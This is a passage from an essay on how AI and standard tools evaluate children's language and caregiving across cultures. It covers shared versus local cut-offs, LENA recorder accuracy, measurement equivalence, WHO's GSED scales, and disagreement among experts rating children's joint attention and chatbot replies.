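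ASHA's advice to discern whether a practice is truly a cultural variation or is harmful doesn't help here, because a practice can be both. A child can also have a disorder in a family whose practices are healthy. If the girl's cousins play as quietly as she does but turn round when an adult calls them, and she doesn't, the family's customs don't explain the difference. The number of such children a more lenient evaluator would miss depends on where its makers set the cut-off.

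Many families want their children to do well at school, and they might reasonably resent an expert who kept quiet about vocabulary out of respect for their culture. Golinkoff and colleagues fear that denying the gap would make people suspicious of programmes that work. They cite Educare, an American programme that takes children from as young as nine months. After a year, the children understood and used more language than a similar control group. This result supports the programme, but it doesn't justify grading parents. A family that wants help with school should be able to get it, including an honest account of how strong the evidence is. Giving that help is quite different from telling a family that never asked that its interaction is poor.

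Describing what "a culture" wants can also hide disagreement within it. *Cultural Competence Reexamined* criticises models of cultural competence in health care for often presenting culture as fixed, and ASHA warns clinicians against treating members of a group as naturally alike. The girl's father may think children should work things out for themselves, while her grandmother thinks he should talk to her more. Even when everyone in a group agrees, their judgement can mislead. When Adair and colleagues showed their film to children at the other schools, the children all thought the learning in it was terrible because the pupils were loud and disobedient. Adair and colleagues concluded that these children had picked up a poor idea of learning from their own, stricter classrooms.

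Disagreement matters little to a standard based on harm, because that standard doesn't depend on who approves. It is a bigger problem for the idea that families should choose the goals, since a father and a grandmother may choose differently and a two-year-old can't take part. There is no general solution, but a clinician can at least listen to both adults.

### A test for legitimacy

Anyone deciding whether an evaluator should mark a practice down could ask four questions.

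1. What harm does the standard exist to detect? "Late talking" is specific enough to check, but "poor interaction" is not.
2. Do children who grow up with the practice suffer that harm more often than comparable children, ideally in the same community?
3. Does the harm depend on a goal, such as doing well in a particular school system, and does the family share that goal?
4. Whatever the family's practices, is this child having more difficulty than other children in the same community?

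If the practice doesn't make the harm more likely, it is legitimate variation with respect to that harm. If it makes a child less prepared for some goal, the evaluator could report this to families who have that goal. Often nobody will have the evidence to decide, and the evaluator should then say so instead of giving a grade. A more serious possible harm would justify raising a concern on weaker evidence. A child who is struggling compared with local peers needs an assessment even if the practice is legitimate.

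Some caregivers seldom speak to infants. The evidence described earlier favours treating this as a legitimate difference if the concern is late talking, but it may well put a child at a disadvantage in vocabulary on starting school. A caregiver's quietness is not a sign of disorder in either case. Checking whether the child understands familiar words would be a better way to detect a delay than counting the words the caregiver says.

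Clinicians usually treat little eye contact as a sign of a difficulty, not as a cause. It is probably a weaker sign on Tanna or among the Agta, where people look at each other less, but the researchers there didn't follow the infants to see whether those who looked least had difficulties later. The practice is plausibly legitimate, but nobody has shown that it is. For an individual child, the more useful evidence is whether she responds to a touch, follows a pointing finger or brings people things to look at, as her cousins do.

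Physical punishment fails the test because the harms at issue include pain and fear, and hitting causes pain wherever it happens, as it is meant to. Parents who hit may have a reasonable goal, such as keeping a child away from a fire, but they can pursue it in other ways. The longer-term effects are harder to establish, since a child's bad behaviour can provoke punishment as well as result from it. Local approval might change how a child understands being hit, and so how much lasting harm it does, but it doesn't remove the pain. Physical punishment doesn't imply that the parent or the child has a disorder. Stein and colleagues recommend social and educational measures against racism, and similar measures seem right for most physical punishment, though a child in danger of injury needs immediate protection.

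## What happens when one cut-off is used for everyone

An evaluator that reports problems usually relies on a *cut-off*, a score below which it flags the child. Developers generally set the cut-off using a reference population, for example at the score that only a tenth of those children fall below. A *false alarm* is a flag on a child who doesn't have the problem, and a *missed case* is a child who has the problem but isn't flagged. Raising the cut-off leads to more false alarms and fewer missed cases, and lowering it does the opposite.

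If a harmless practice lowers scores throughout a community, a cut-off set elsewhere will produce extra false alarms there. This would happen even with a perfectly accurate evaluator, and real evaluators also make measurement errors. LENA, the wearable recorder mentioned earlier, is a useful example because researchers have often compared its counts of talk with human counts.

### How LENA counts

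A child wears the recorder for up to 16 hours. The software then divides the audio into stretches and labels each one as the child, another child, a woman, a man, a television, noise, silence or several sounds at once. It doesn't recognise what anyone said, but uses these labels to estimate how many words adults said nearby, how often the child made speech-like sounds, and how many *conversational turns* took place. LENA, the American nonprofit behind the recorder, counts a turn when an adult speaks and the child follows within five seconds, or the other way round.

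LENA calls the device a "talk pedometer". Libraries, hospitals and school districts use it in programmes that give parents or teachers feedback on their counts and coach them on how to talk with children more. The programmes are based on the concern behind the word gap, that some children hear too little talk. According to LENA, the adults who talk least tend to overestimate their talk the most, which would be a good reason to show them their counts. Clinicians can also use the counts to compare a child with others of the same age.

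The comparison group comes from around Denver. Richards (2008), in *Natural Language Study*, describes it as 329 normally developing infants and toddlers from English-only homes, with mothers whose education matched the US census. The developers also trained the software on children learning North American English. For families elsewhere, LENA's counts may therefore be less accurate and the comparison group less suitable.

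*Accuracy of the Language Environment Analysis System Segmentation and Metrics* (Cristia, Bulgarelli and Bergelson, 2020) reviewed 33 studies that checked LENA against human annotators. LENA's adult word counts had an average correlation with human counts of 0.79 over 13 studies, where 1 is a perfect match. For conversational turns, the average was only 0.36 over six studies, ranging from about zero in a Korean study to 0.7 in a Vietnamese one. LENA also found about a third fewer turns than people did.

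Suppose the cut-off is set at the lowest tenth of children, and that the true counts and LENA's counts both follow bell curves. By a rough calculation, LENA would place about 55% of the children who are really in the lowest tenth for adult words below the cut-off. For turns, it would place only about 25% there, compared with 10% if it ranked children at random. These figures may be too pessimistic, because the studies of turns used about ten minutes of audio per child on average, and some errors probably cancel out over a whole day.

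Gilkerson, Richards and Warren (2018), in *Language Experience in the Second Year of Life and Language Outcomes*, found that LENA's turn counts at 18 to 24 months predicted children's IQ and language skills ten years later. But as with the amount of talk, the link may partly reflect how advanced the child already was, since a toddler who vocalises a lot creates more chances for a turn.

The review could not establish whether LENA is less accurate for families unlike those in Denver, because only eight of the 33 studies involved children who matched the training sample and too few studies reported comparable figures. *From data to discovery* adds that research teams annotate their recordings differently, so a poor result in one language may reflect the team's method. For example, *The Effect of LENA (Language ENvironment Analysis) for Children with Hearing Loss* notes that LENA's guide tells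 annotators to leave out overlapping speech, even if a person could follow it. Annotators who follow this rule will agree with the software more often, because the software also leaves out overlapping speech. The rule might matter little in a quiet home, but it could hide a lot of speech on Rossel Island, where about six other people talk near a child in a typical clip.

### Miscounting and misinterpreting

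The earlier distinction between misperceiving a family and applying a standard that doesn't fit it also holds for counts. If a LENA report puts a child in the lowest tenth for turns, the software may have miscounted, perhaps because several people were talking at once. Or the count may be right, and the mistake is to conclude from it that the child gets too little conversation.

In the Yucatec village described earlier, 65% of the speech addressed to 13-month-olds came from other children. LENA's definition of a turn requires an adult, so none of this speech could produce one. Even if LENA counted every exchange with adults correctly, it would record few turns for a one-year-old who chatters with her sisters all day, and the count would understate how much conversation she has.

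LENA acknowledges that its word counts may be less accurate in some languages, but expects the error to stay consistent, so that families can still track change. This is reasonable for a family comparing this month with last month, as long as the home stays about as noisy and crowded. But a consistent error still distorts a comparison with families in Denver. If the count is always a third too low, the family will always look less talkative than it is.

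### One cut-off in two communities

An invented test given in two invented communities shows what a shared cut-off does when nobody miscounts. In community A, the average score is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average, is 15. LENA uses a similar scale for one of its parent questionnaires. If A's scores follow a bell curve, a tenth of its children score below about 81, which is 1.28 standard deviations below average, so the developer sets the cut-off there.

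In community B the scores spread just as widely, but the average is 85, one standard deviation lower. The same cut-off is only about four points, or 0.28 standard deviations, below that average, so about 39% of B's children fall below it and are flagged.

The difference between the communities doesn't have to be so large. If B's average were half a standard deviation lower than A's, the test would flag about 22% of B's children, still more than twice the share in A. Even if the averages were equal, it would flag about 20% of B's children if their scores were spread one and a half times as widely as A's.

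Suppose 7% of the children in each community have a language disorder, and the test catches 80% of them. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other children in A and 35% of the other children in B, which is roughly what the flagging rates above imply. The table shows the result for 1,000 children in each community.

| | Community A | Community B |
|---|---|---|
| Children with a disorder | 70 | 70 |
| Correct flags | 56 | 56 |
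| Missed cases | 14 | 14 |
| False alarms | about 47 | about 326 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 55% | 15% |

A flag from this test is more likely right than wrong in A, but wrong about six times out of seven in B. A clinician who learned to trust the test in A would badly misjudge families in B. The example slightly understates the test's accuracy in B, because lower scores there would probably also lead it to flag more of the children who have a disorder. But even if it flagged all 70, only 18% of its flags would be correct.

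A shared cut-off can also miss children with a disorder. In a community that scores one standard deviation above A, the test would flag only about 11 in 1,000 children, so it would miss at least 59 of the 70 who have a disorder. Something like this could happen with LENA's word count, which includes overheard speech. In the recordings compared earlier, Rossel children heard about 23 minutes an hour of talk addressed to them or to adults, roughly twice as much as North American children. If the software picked up all that talk, a Rossel child with a serious language difficulty might still get a reassuring report about the home.

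These calculations concern tests that compare a child's score with a norm. GPT-4.1 assigned grades directly, so a misplaced numerical cut-off can't explain its many false alarms about joint attention. But any evaluator that sorts children into "Poor" and "not Poor" has an implicit cut-off, so the same arithmetic of correct and false flags applies to it.

### Local norms

The obvious remedy is to give each community its own norms. In B, a local cut-off of about 66 would flag 10% of children instead of 39%. If B scores lower only because of a harmless practice, a flag there becomes about as trustworthy as a flag in A.

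But a local norm flags 10% of children whatever the reason for their low scores. Suppose many children in B can't hear well because of untreated ear infections, and 20% of the children need help. Out of 1,000 children, 200 need help and the local norm flags 100, so it misses at least half of those who need help. The shared cut-off would flag about 390 children, so it could in principle catch all 200. Local norms can identify a child who is doing worse than her neighbours, but they hide a problem that most of the neighbours share.

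Local norms also require a lot of local data. With a random sample of 100 children, a cut-off meant to flag 10% of a community could easily flag between 4% and 16%. The Tseltal recordings covered ten children, which would be far too few. The norms would need updating as well, since speech to infants in one Yucatec community fell noticeably within six years.

Whether a shared or a local cut-off is better therefore depends on why the scores differ. If they differ partly because of a harmless practice and partly because of poor hearing, neither cut-off will be right.

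### Testing whether a score means the same thing

*Measurement equivalence* means that the same score indicates the same thing in different groups. The groups can still have different averages. A tape measure is equivalent for Dutch and Guatemalan children even if one group is taller on average.

Researchers can test for equivalence by looking for *differential item functioning*. They take children from two groups who have the same overall ability and check whether they do equally well on each item. If children in one group fail "uses a spoon" more often than equally able children in the other, the item may be measuring how families eat. The same method works for questionnaires. *Psychometric properties of the Armenian and Georgian versions of the PHQ-9, GAD-7* reports that the statement "I have felt calm and relaxed" functioned differently in the two countries. An anxiety questionnaire in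 the same study also failed an overall test of equivalence, although no single question stood out as the cause.

Researchers usually run overall tests in steps, checking whether the same questions group together in each group, whether each question is equally strongly related to the underlying trait, and whether people with the same level of the trait give the same answers. Some also check whether the answers contain the same amount of random error in each group. *Cross-cultural validity of the Pediatric Symptom Checklist* applies these steps to a mental health questionnaire for young people in five countries, and counts a step as passed if a standard measure of fit worsens by no more than 0.01. The questionnaire passed every step for boys and girls within each country. This supports using one cut-off for both sexes within a country such as Ghana, but it doesn't show that the same cut-off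 would suit both Ghana and Tanzania.

These methods can't detect a bias that affects every item equally. If all the questions are harder for rural children because adults in their communities seldom quiz them, rural children will appear less able in the analysis. The methods also need several items to compare, so they can't be used on a LENA word count, which is a single number.

Checking scores against later outcomes avoids both difficulties. Researchers could follow the children in communities A and B until age five. Suppose a quarter of the children in A who scored 81 turn out to have a language disorder. If the same is true in B, a score of 81 indicates the same risk in both places. In that case, disorders really are more common in B, and the shared cut-off is fair even though it flags more children there. If children in B reach that level of risk only at a score of 66, the local cut-off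 is better. Such a study takes years, and the language test at age five would also have to be equivalent in both communities.

Sometimes a higher score goes with better outcomes in one group and worse outcomes in another, and moving the cut-off can't correct that. In the Mozambican study described earlier, infants with more joint attention tended to have larger vocabularies in the city and smaller ones in the countryside. The evidence on talk is more encouraging. *Everyday language input and production in 1,001 children from six continents* (Bergelson, 2023) found that children vocalised more where adults talked more. But children who vocalise a lot aren't necessarily learning language well, and both measurements came from the same recordings.

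### A scale for many countries

The World Health Organization's *Global Scales for Early Development (GSED)* measure development in children up to age three and are meant to work the same way everywhere. In the short form, caregivers answer 139 questions about what a child can do. In the long form, an assessor looks for 155 skills while the child plays with a simple kit. Both forms measure the child's skills, not the caregiver's behavior, so a quiet parent doesn't directly lower the score.

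McCray, McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *The creation of the Global Scales for Early Development (GSED)*, started with 2,211 items from 18 existing tests, along with results for 66,075 children in 32 countries. Statistical modelling reduced these to 807 items. Experts then looked for items that would be hard to use in some places, such as climbing stairs where few buildings have them, or using "the" and "a" in languages without articles.

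The model assumes that a child's chance of passing an item depends only on the child's ability, β, and the item's difficulty, δ:

probability of passing = e^(β − δ) / (1 + e^(β − δ))

A child whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of passing it, and a child whose ability is one unit higher has about a 73% chance. The formula contains no term for country, so children of the same ability in Bangladesh and Tanzania should have the same chance of passing. An item that is much harder in one country than the model predicts will fit badly, and the researchers can drop it.

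van Buuren, Eekhout and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing comparability in early child development assessment with the D-score*, tested the two forms on 4,374 children in Bangladesh, Pakistan and Tanzania. They removed only one item for poor fit, and the two forms gave closely matching scores. According to *Adaptation and Implementation of the Global Scales for Early Development (GSED) Tool*, the scales also correlated above 0.88 with the Bayley scales, an established test. Some of that agreement probably just reflects age, since three-year-olds do more than babies on any such test.

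The items fitted well partly because the researchers had already discarded most of those that didn't. The remaining items measure the skills that develop most similarly across countries. Van Buuren and colleagues say that the measure may leave out skills that cultures value differently, such as obedience and sharing. Of 770 items that experts sorted by topic, 419 concerned movement and only 40 concerned social and emotional skills. The movement items fitted best, and the social and emotional ones worst. This is discouraging for anyone who wants an equivalent measure of joint attention, which is much closer to social and emotional skills than to movement.

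Even an item that looks neutral can distort test results. Merchant (2025) reports that some objects in the kit were unfamiliar to the children, who needed extra time to understand the task. Under a strict time limit, that delay could easily look like slow development.

van Buuren and colleagues also offer an alternative to choosing between local norms and norms from a rich country. They calculated a preliminary standard from 2,295 of the children, leaving out those who had faced major known biological or environmental risks. Under a standard like this, undernourished children don't lower the bar for each other, and nobody compares them with toddlers in Denver. The choice of risks still matters, however. If the list included "adults seldom talk to the child", the standard would treat sparse talk as harmful before anyone had tested whether it was. Families who avoid the major risks may also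 be better off than their neighbours and raise their children somewhat differently.

WHO's testing is unusually thorough. In *Protocol for validation of the Global Scales for Early Development (GSED)*, Cavallera, Lancaster and colleagues (2023) planned to assess 1,248 children in each of seven countries, look for items that function differently between countries, and retest 504 children per country six months later. *GSED Core Model* (2026) presents a single scale built from seven sites. Yet WHO says the scores are suitable only for comparing groups, not for screening or diagnosing individual children, although it is studying whether the scales could identify children at risk. An app that flags one family from a few minutes of video is attempting something WHO doesn't yet recommend, even with WHO's far better data.

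## How far experts agree with one another

The calculations about communities A and B assumed that somebody knows which children really have a disorder. Developers who train an evaluator on expert labels usually have only the experts' opinions, and experts who watch the same child often disagree.

Simply counting how often experts agree can mislead. If two clinicians each call 90% of clips fine, they will agree on about 82% of clips even if they pick the clips at random. *Krippendorff's alpha* corrects for this by comparing the experts' actual disagreement with the disagreement that would result from shuffling all their labels:

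alpha = 1 − (actual disagreement / disagreement after shuffling)

As with kappa, an alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. When the labels have an order, a split between Strong and Poor counts as a larger disagreement than one between Strong and Moderate. Researchers commonly treat an alpha below 0.67 as too low to support conclusions.

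Researchers often measure agreement on numerical scores with the *intraclass correlation*, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the things being rated. The rest comes from chance or from differences between the raters, such as one being stricter. By one common convention, a value below 0.40 is poor and a value of 0.75 or more is excellent. The value can be low even when raters nearly agree. If every essay deserves a 4 or a 5, two markers who never differ by more than a point may still get a low value, because the essays differ so little.

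### Why three pathologists split

The three pathologists in Shi and Choo's study of joint attention agreed with an overall alpha of 0.19. By a rough calculation from their label counts, two of them gave the same label to about 60% of the five-second segments on average. They would have matched on about 53% if each had assigned labels at random in the same proportions.

Some of this low agreement may come from the method. Moderate was so common that agreeing on it adds little to alpha. Unmarked segments also counted as Moderate, so an apparent disagreement may mean only that one pathologist stopped the video and another let it run. But the pathologists did differ about which segments were Poor. Two of them each gave that label to 51 segments, but they could have agreed on at most ten of them, because only ten segments had a majority for Poor. They would have agreed on about four by chance.

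In the second segment of Video 11, a child sits on the floor with a toy aeroplane and says, "I want to go to the Bahamas. Fly there now." The child doesn't look at the parent. The pathologists gave this segment three different grades, and each grade follows from what that pathologist looks for:

- **Moderate.** One pathologist defines joint attention as sharing focus and intent with another person, and weighs gaze, gesture, speech and emotion together. The imaginative talk counted in the child's favour.
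- **Poor.** Another relies mainly on gaze, and wants to see the child look between the adult and the object. This child never did.
- **Strong.** The third thinks of joint attention as a shared emotional and cognitive moment, in which intention matters more than any particular behaviour. The child's words and movements seemed clear evidence of an intention to communicate.

The pathologist who relies on gaze and the one who looks for intention differ in more than strictness. In one segment of Video 21, a child silently looks back and forth between a toy and the parent's hands while reaching for the toy. In another, the child points at a toy lion without speaking. The pathologist who relies on gaze called both segments Strong, and the one who looks for intention called both Poor. A developer can correct for a strict grader by raising all of that person's grades, but that wouldn't reconcile these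 two pathologists.

The pathologists' definitions don't fully predict their grades either. The pathologist who looks for intention had listed pointing as something to look for in preschoolers, but the gesture of the child who pointed at the lion seemed mechanical, so the pathologist graded that child Poor. That grade may well be right, but nobody could have predicted it from the definition.

The pathologist who weighs all the cues agreed most with the one who relies on gaze (alpha of 0.31) and less with the one who looks for intention (0.15). The latter two agreed least with each other (0.11). Majority voting therefore probably overruled the pathologist who looks for intention more often than it overruled the other two. That pathologist has 23 years of experience, while the others have seven and nine, but three people are too few to show whether experience explains the difference.

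Shi and Choo dropped the 23 segments on which all three pathologists gave different grades. If the three had graded independently, they would have produced about 40 such segments, so their judgments do have something in common. But dropping these segments meant that GPT-4.1 wasn't tested on the cases that most divided the experts.

The three pathologists tended to agree when the cues were consistent. For example, they all gave a Strong to a child who said "oh" and watched a parent lay out coins. They disagreed when a child talked without looking, or looked without talking. Families who share attention mainly through touch, or who seldom talk during play, would probably produce more of these mixed cases than the demonstration videos did. If so, experts may disagree most about the families an evaluator is most likely to misjudge, although the study didn't test this.

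People can agree much better about what happened in a video than about how to grade the child. The two researchers who checked Gemini's descriptions of the videos agreed with a kappa of 0.92. Checking a description against explicit rules is easier than grading a child, but the result still suggests that the pathologists differed more in how they judged the videos than in what they saw.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 chatbot replies

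*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) found similar disagreement among psychiatrists who rated chatbots' replies to people with mental health problems. The study does not bear directly on caregiving, but it looks more closely at why experts disagree.

The researchers invented messages from users, varying how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. Four AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, each answered 90 messages. Three psychiatrists spent 90 minutes practising together with the rating scales, then separately scored all 360 replies from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model wrote each reply. The researchers interviewed each psychiatrist afterwards.

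The table shows the intraclass correlation for a single psychiatrist's scores, followed by each psychiatrist's average.

| Factor | Intraclass correlation | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
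| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Practical advice and encouragement | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Every figure indicates poor agreement by the usual convention. Many of the averages are close to 4 or above, so the figures may be low partly because the replies were all fairly good, like the essays that all deserve a 4 or a 5. This explanation is most plausible for the two harm factors, but it can't explain why Psychiatrist C's average for boundaries was 1.69 points below Psychiatrist A's.

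Jafari and colleagues also measured how far the three scores for a reply typically lay from their average. The distance was largest for replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations (0.602 points) or supporting suicidal thoughts (0.598), and smallest for replies about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD, 0.461). The paper describes suicide and self-harm as the areas of most disagreement, although the figure for hallucinations is slightly higher in its table. The difference between suicide and ADHD is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.022), but it is only about 0.14 points. The psychiatrists disagreed quite a lot on every topic, and somewhat more on those where mistakes are most dangerous.

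In the interviews, each psychiatrist described a different *expert framework*, a coherent set of priorities for judging cases. Psychiatrist A first asks whether a reply could hurt someone, and generally passes replies that couldn't. Psychiatrist B asks whether the reply would lead the person to seek help. B fails safe but cold replies because the person may close the chat and not try again. Psychiatrist C puts cultural context and the person's stage of development first. C thinks a reply that suits one community may be wrong for another. C also wants a chatbot to disclose its limits, because it can't determine how isolated users are or whom they can turn to.

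C gave by far the lowest scores for empathy and boundaries. An expert who cares about culture can still grade strictly, so adding one to a panel won't necessarily raise the grades of unfamiliar families. A pathologist with C's outlook might object to grading the girl with the train track without knowing more about her family.

### Which way the harm scales run

The paper is inconsistent about which end of the harm scale is worse. In the results, Jafari and colleagues say that higher scores mean more potential harm, and conclude that C saw the replies as the most harmful and the least helpful. But their methods section says that 1 is the worst score and 5 the best. On the severity scale in the appendix, too, 5 means that a reply has no foreseeable harm and 1 means that it makes death or irreversible harm likely.

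The appendix is probably right, since the psychiatrists had those descriptions on screen as they scored. In that case, C thought the replies less harmful than A and B did, even though A is the one who puts safety first. C's view could still be coherent. In the interview, C said the harm was often a missed chance to direct someone towards help, which fits replies that are rarely dangerous but often inadequate. But the paper presents a different pattern as evidence of C's framework.

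### The boundaries factor

The psychiatrists disagreed most about whether a chatbot made its limits clear. Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. Psychiatrist A gave 170 replies a 4, and C gave 163 of those a 2.

In the interviews, C reported giving a high score only when a reply reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Jafari and colleagues treat this as a conflict of values that averaging scores can't settle.

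The wording of the scale may explain much of the disagreement. A score of 2 means "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", while a 4 requires a clear statement of the chatbot's role and a recommendation of professional care where warranted. A reply that recommends seeing a doctor, doesn't overstep, and never mentions that it comes from an AI meets half of each description. C could give it a 2 and A a 4 because they read the scale differently.

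Asking separate questions would probably remove most of this disagreement. A and C could hardly disagree about whether a reply states that it comes from an AI, and they might agree fairly well on whether it gives a diagnosis. They could still disagree about whether a chatbot should include the statement, but that is a policy question that someone could decide once instead of 360 times.

The alpha for boundaries was −0.203. Jafari and colleagues take this to mean that when one psychiatrist gave a high score, the others tended to give a low one. But a constant difference in strictness also makes alpha negative. If one rater always gave a 2 and another always gave a 4, alpha would be close to −1. The intraclass correlation for boundaries was slightly positive, so the psychiatrists' scores tended, if anything, to rise and fall together.

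### Noise, ambiguity and frameworks

Jafari and colleagues doubt that more training or discussion would resolve the disagreement. They point out that the psychiatrists had already practised together, that each applied a coherent framework, and that there may be no correct answer. They also worry that longer discussion would make the psychiatrists conform instead of judging independently.

Whether they are right depends on the cause of the disagreement. Some of it may be *noise*, meaning that the same expert would give a different score on another day. Researchers can measure noise by asking experts to rate the same items twice, but Jafari and colleagues didn't do this. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) asked experts to rescore business proposals after about three months. The experts gave the same score 37.5% of the time and moved by one point the rest of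 the time. The percentages are all multiples of 12.5%, so the sample may have been very small. Psychiatrists A and C gave the same score as each other 33% of the time, which is only slightly less often than the experts in Lin and Hirota's study repeated their own scores, though the comparison is loose.

*Ambiguity* could explain why C gave so many 2s, if the scale has two reasonable readings and each psychiatrist settled on one. Noise can't, because it would push scores up as often as down. The evidence can also be ambiguous. "Fly there now" might be an order to the toy aeroplane or an invitation to the parent, and a longer clip might show which. Clearer questions, more context and a "can't tell" option all reduce this kind of disagreement.

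Experts differ in framework when they agree about what happened and what the question means but still weigh things differently. The interviews are evidence that the psychiatrists differed in this way. However, the researchers held them after the scoring and used them to explain the patterns they had found, and people can easily give tidier reasons for their scores than they had at the time. With only one psychiatrist per framework, it is also hard to tell a clinical philosophy from one person's habits.

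Frameworks also include predictions that evidence could test. Researchers could check whether people abandon a chatbot that sounds cold, as B expects, and whether reminding users that they are talking to an AI makes them more likely to see a doctor. One of the psychiatrists rightly objected that "There's no blood test for a good response," but researchers can still track how people fare afterwards. For the pathologists, a long enough study could show whether shared gaze or apparent intention better predicts how a child's language develops.

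Some disagreement would probably remain after all this. People could agree on every fact and still disagree about how many users it is acceptable to put off with a cautious reply in order to protect one. But the study shows only that one 90-minute session didn't produce agreement. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that further training might help, and they call for other panels to repeat the work.

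A larger panel would reduce noise. The standard formula for averaging raters implies that nine psychiatrists like these would raise the intraclass correlation for all the factors together from 0.27 to 0.75, and that the boundaries factor would need 32 psychiatrists to reach the same level. But a stable average of two incompatible standards may still not match what any expert believes. The average of A's 4 and C's 2 is a 3, which on this scale means a partial disclaimer in a reply that is mildly too directive. That description doesn't fit a reply that has no disclaimer and simply recommends a doctor.

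### Narrower questions

Experts often agree poorly on overall verdicts. In *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy*, Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues (2026) asked clinicians to compare replies from a specially trained chatbot and the original model. The clinicians' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.184 on which reply was safer and only 0.048 on which they preferred overall.

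This is partly because the clinicians mostly preferred the trained chatbot. Where there was a clear winner, an individual clinician matched the majority of the others 65.5% of the time on overall preference. An AI judge that chose the trained chatbot every time matched the clinicians' majority 70.3% of the time, yet its kappa was zero. That zero is fair in one sense, because a judge that always gives the same answer provides no information about individual cases.

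Experts agree more on questions about something visible. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025), three experts rated 200 conversations in which one person supported another. Across 21 questions, their agreement (alpha) ranged from 0.29 to 0.78, with a median of 0.55. They agreed well on how much practical advice the supporter gave (median kappa of 0.77), but poorly on whether a reply showed that the supporter understood the other person's feelings (0.29). The experts had little or no training together, so these figures could probably be higher.

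In Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, two people answered seven yes-or-no questions about chatbots' replies to users with psychosis. After the researchers refined the unclear questions, the two raters' kappa was 0.80. Neither rater had clinical training, so the result doesn't measure how far experts agree. It does show that clear questions can help raters agree, even on psychosis, which was among the topics on which the psychiatrists disagreed most.

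Experts don't always agree when the questions are narrower. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) broke emotional support down into specific behaviours, and two clinically trained raters coded 60 replies. Their kappa was 0.80 for soothing the user and 0.69 for offering another perspective, but only 0.40 for endorsing the user's version of events. The last figure is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.64.

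Narrow questions can also hide disagreement about how the answers should count. One of the seven questions in Reese and colleagues' study treats challenging the user's delusion as a fault, though they say elsewhere that guidelines encourage clinicians to help patients re-evaluate such beliefs. There may be good reason to hold a chatbot to a different rule, but raters can agree on whether a reply challenged a delusion without agreeing on whether it should have. Pathologists might likewise agree on whether a child looked up within five seconds of a parent's remark, but somebody would still have to decide how much that should count towards the grade.

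Giving a model an expert's stated criteria can make it worse at imitating that expert. Lin and colleagues studied nine experts who had scored business proposals on qualities such as innovativeness and market size. They adjusted a small language model to imitate each expert, using either the expert's background alone or the background plus the stated criteria. Adding the criteria made the model match the expert's scores less often for seven of the nine, by about 1 to 13 percentage points. It helped for one expert and made no difference for the other.

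The experts may rely on knowledge they can't easily put into words, as the pathologist perhaps did when judging the child's pointing to be mechanical. They also wrote down their criteria after scoring, so the criteria may not describe how they scored. But Lin and colleagues tested only one small model and one way of editing it, and a current model might make much better use of the same criteria.

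### When experts agree

High agreement among experts doesn't show that they are right. In one part of Kumar and colleagues' study, the people who asked for support also rated how understood or cared for they felt. The experts' average kappa with one another on this set of questions was 0.60, but their median kappa with the support-seekers was 0.11 on the questions both groups answered. Untrained raters matched the support-seekers better, at 0.33.

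The experts may still be right. Kumar and colleagues suggest that support-seekers and untrained raters may both give generous scores because it seems polite. Feeling supported is also different from receiving good support. But anyone who saw only the experts' agreement with one another would not have known that the recipients disagreed with them so much.

Models can agree with one another for poor reasons too. In Chi and colleagues' study, two AI models from different companies had a kappa of 0.75 on whether a reply endorsed the user's version of events, compared with 0.40 for the clinically trained raters. The models may have been more consistent or, as Chi and colleagues suggest, may have shared a blind spot.

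Shared training can produce agreement among people too. The three psychiatrists all trained in the United States, and the three pathologists hold the same certificates in coaching parents. None of these studies compares panels of experts from different countries or traditions, so they can't show how much of the agreement would remain with a more varied panel. Researchers in some fields also train raters together until their agreement reaches a set level. This is a sensible way to apply a standard consistently, but high agreement reached this way is weak evidence that the standard is good.

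Suppose three pathologists who all require eye contact as a sign of shared attention grade videos of infants on Tanna, where caregivers and infants spend less time face to face. Their alpha might be close to 1. If they are joined by a fourth pathologist who has worked on the island and accepts touch as a sign, alpha will fall, even though the panel now knows more about the infants. A developer who chooses experts for their agreement would leave the fourth pathologist out.

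## Alignment targets that keep more than one expert standard

Suppose the developer does hire the fourth pathologist, who has worked on Tanna. If the evaluator is trained on the majority label, this pathologist's opinion still makes no difference whenever the other three agree, so hiring experts with different views achieves little unless the alignment target preserves their disagreements.

### Five targets for the same five seconds

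In segment 40 of Video 21, a child silently reaches for a toy while looking back and forth between it and the parent's hands. Of the three pathologists who worked with Shi and Choo, the one who relies on gaze rated this Strong, and the one who looks for intention rated it Poor. The one who weighs all the cues rated it Moderate, apparently because the child said nothing.

A *majority* target keeps any grade that at least two of the three experts gave. Here each expert gave a different grade, so the segment drops out of the data. An *average* target converts the grades to numbers, such as 1 for Poor, 2 for Moderate and 3 for Strong, and takes their mean, which is 2, or Moderate. A *distributional* target records that a third of the experts chose each grade. A *framework-specific* target keeps all three verdicts and labels each with the expert framework behind it. An *observation-only* target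 describes the child's glances and the reach for the toy, and leaves the judgement to someone else.

The table compares this segment with the aeroplane clip from Video 11, in which the child talked but didn't look at the parent. The pathologists who rely on gaze and intention swapped grades on that clip.

| Target | Video 21: looks, but doesn't talk | Video 11: talks, but doesn't look |
|---|---|---|
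| Majority | Discarded | Discarded |
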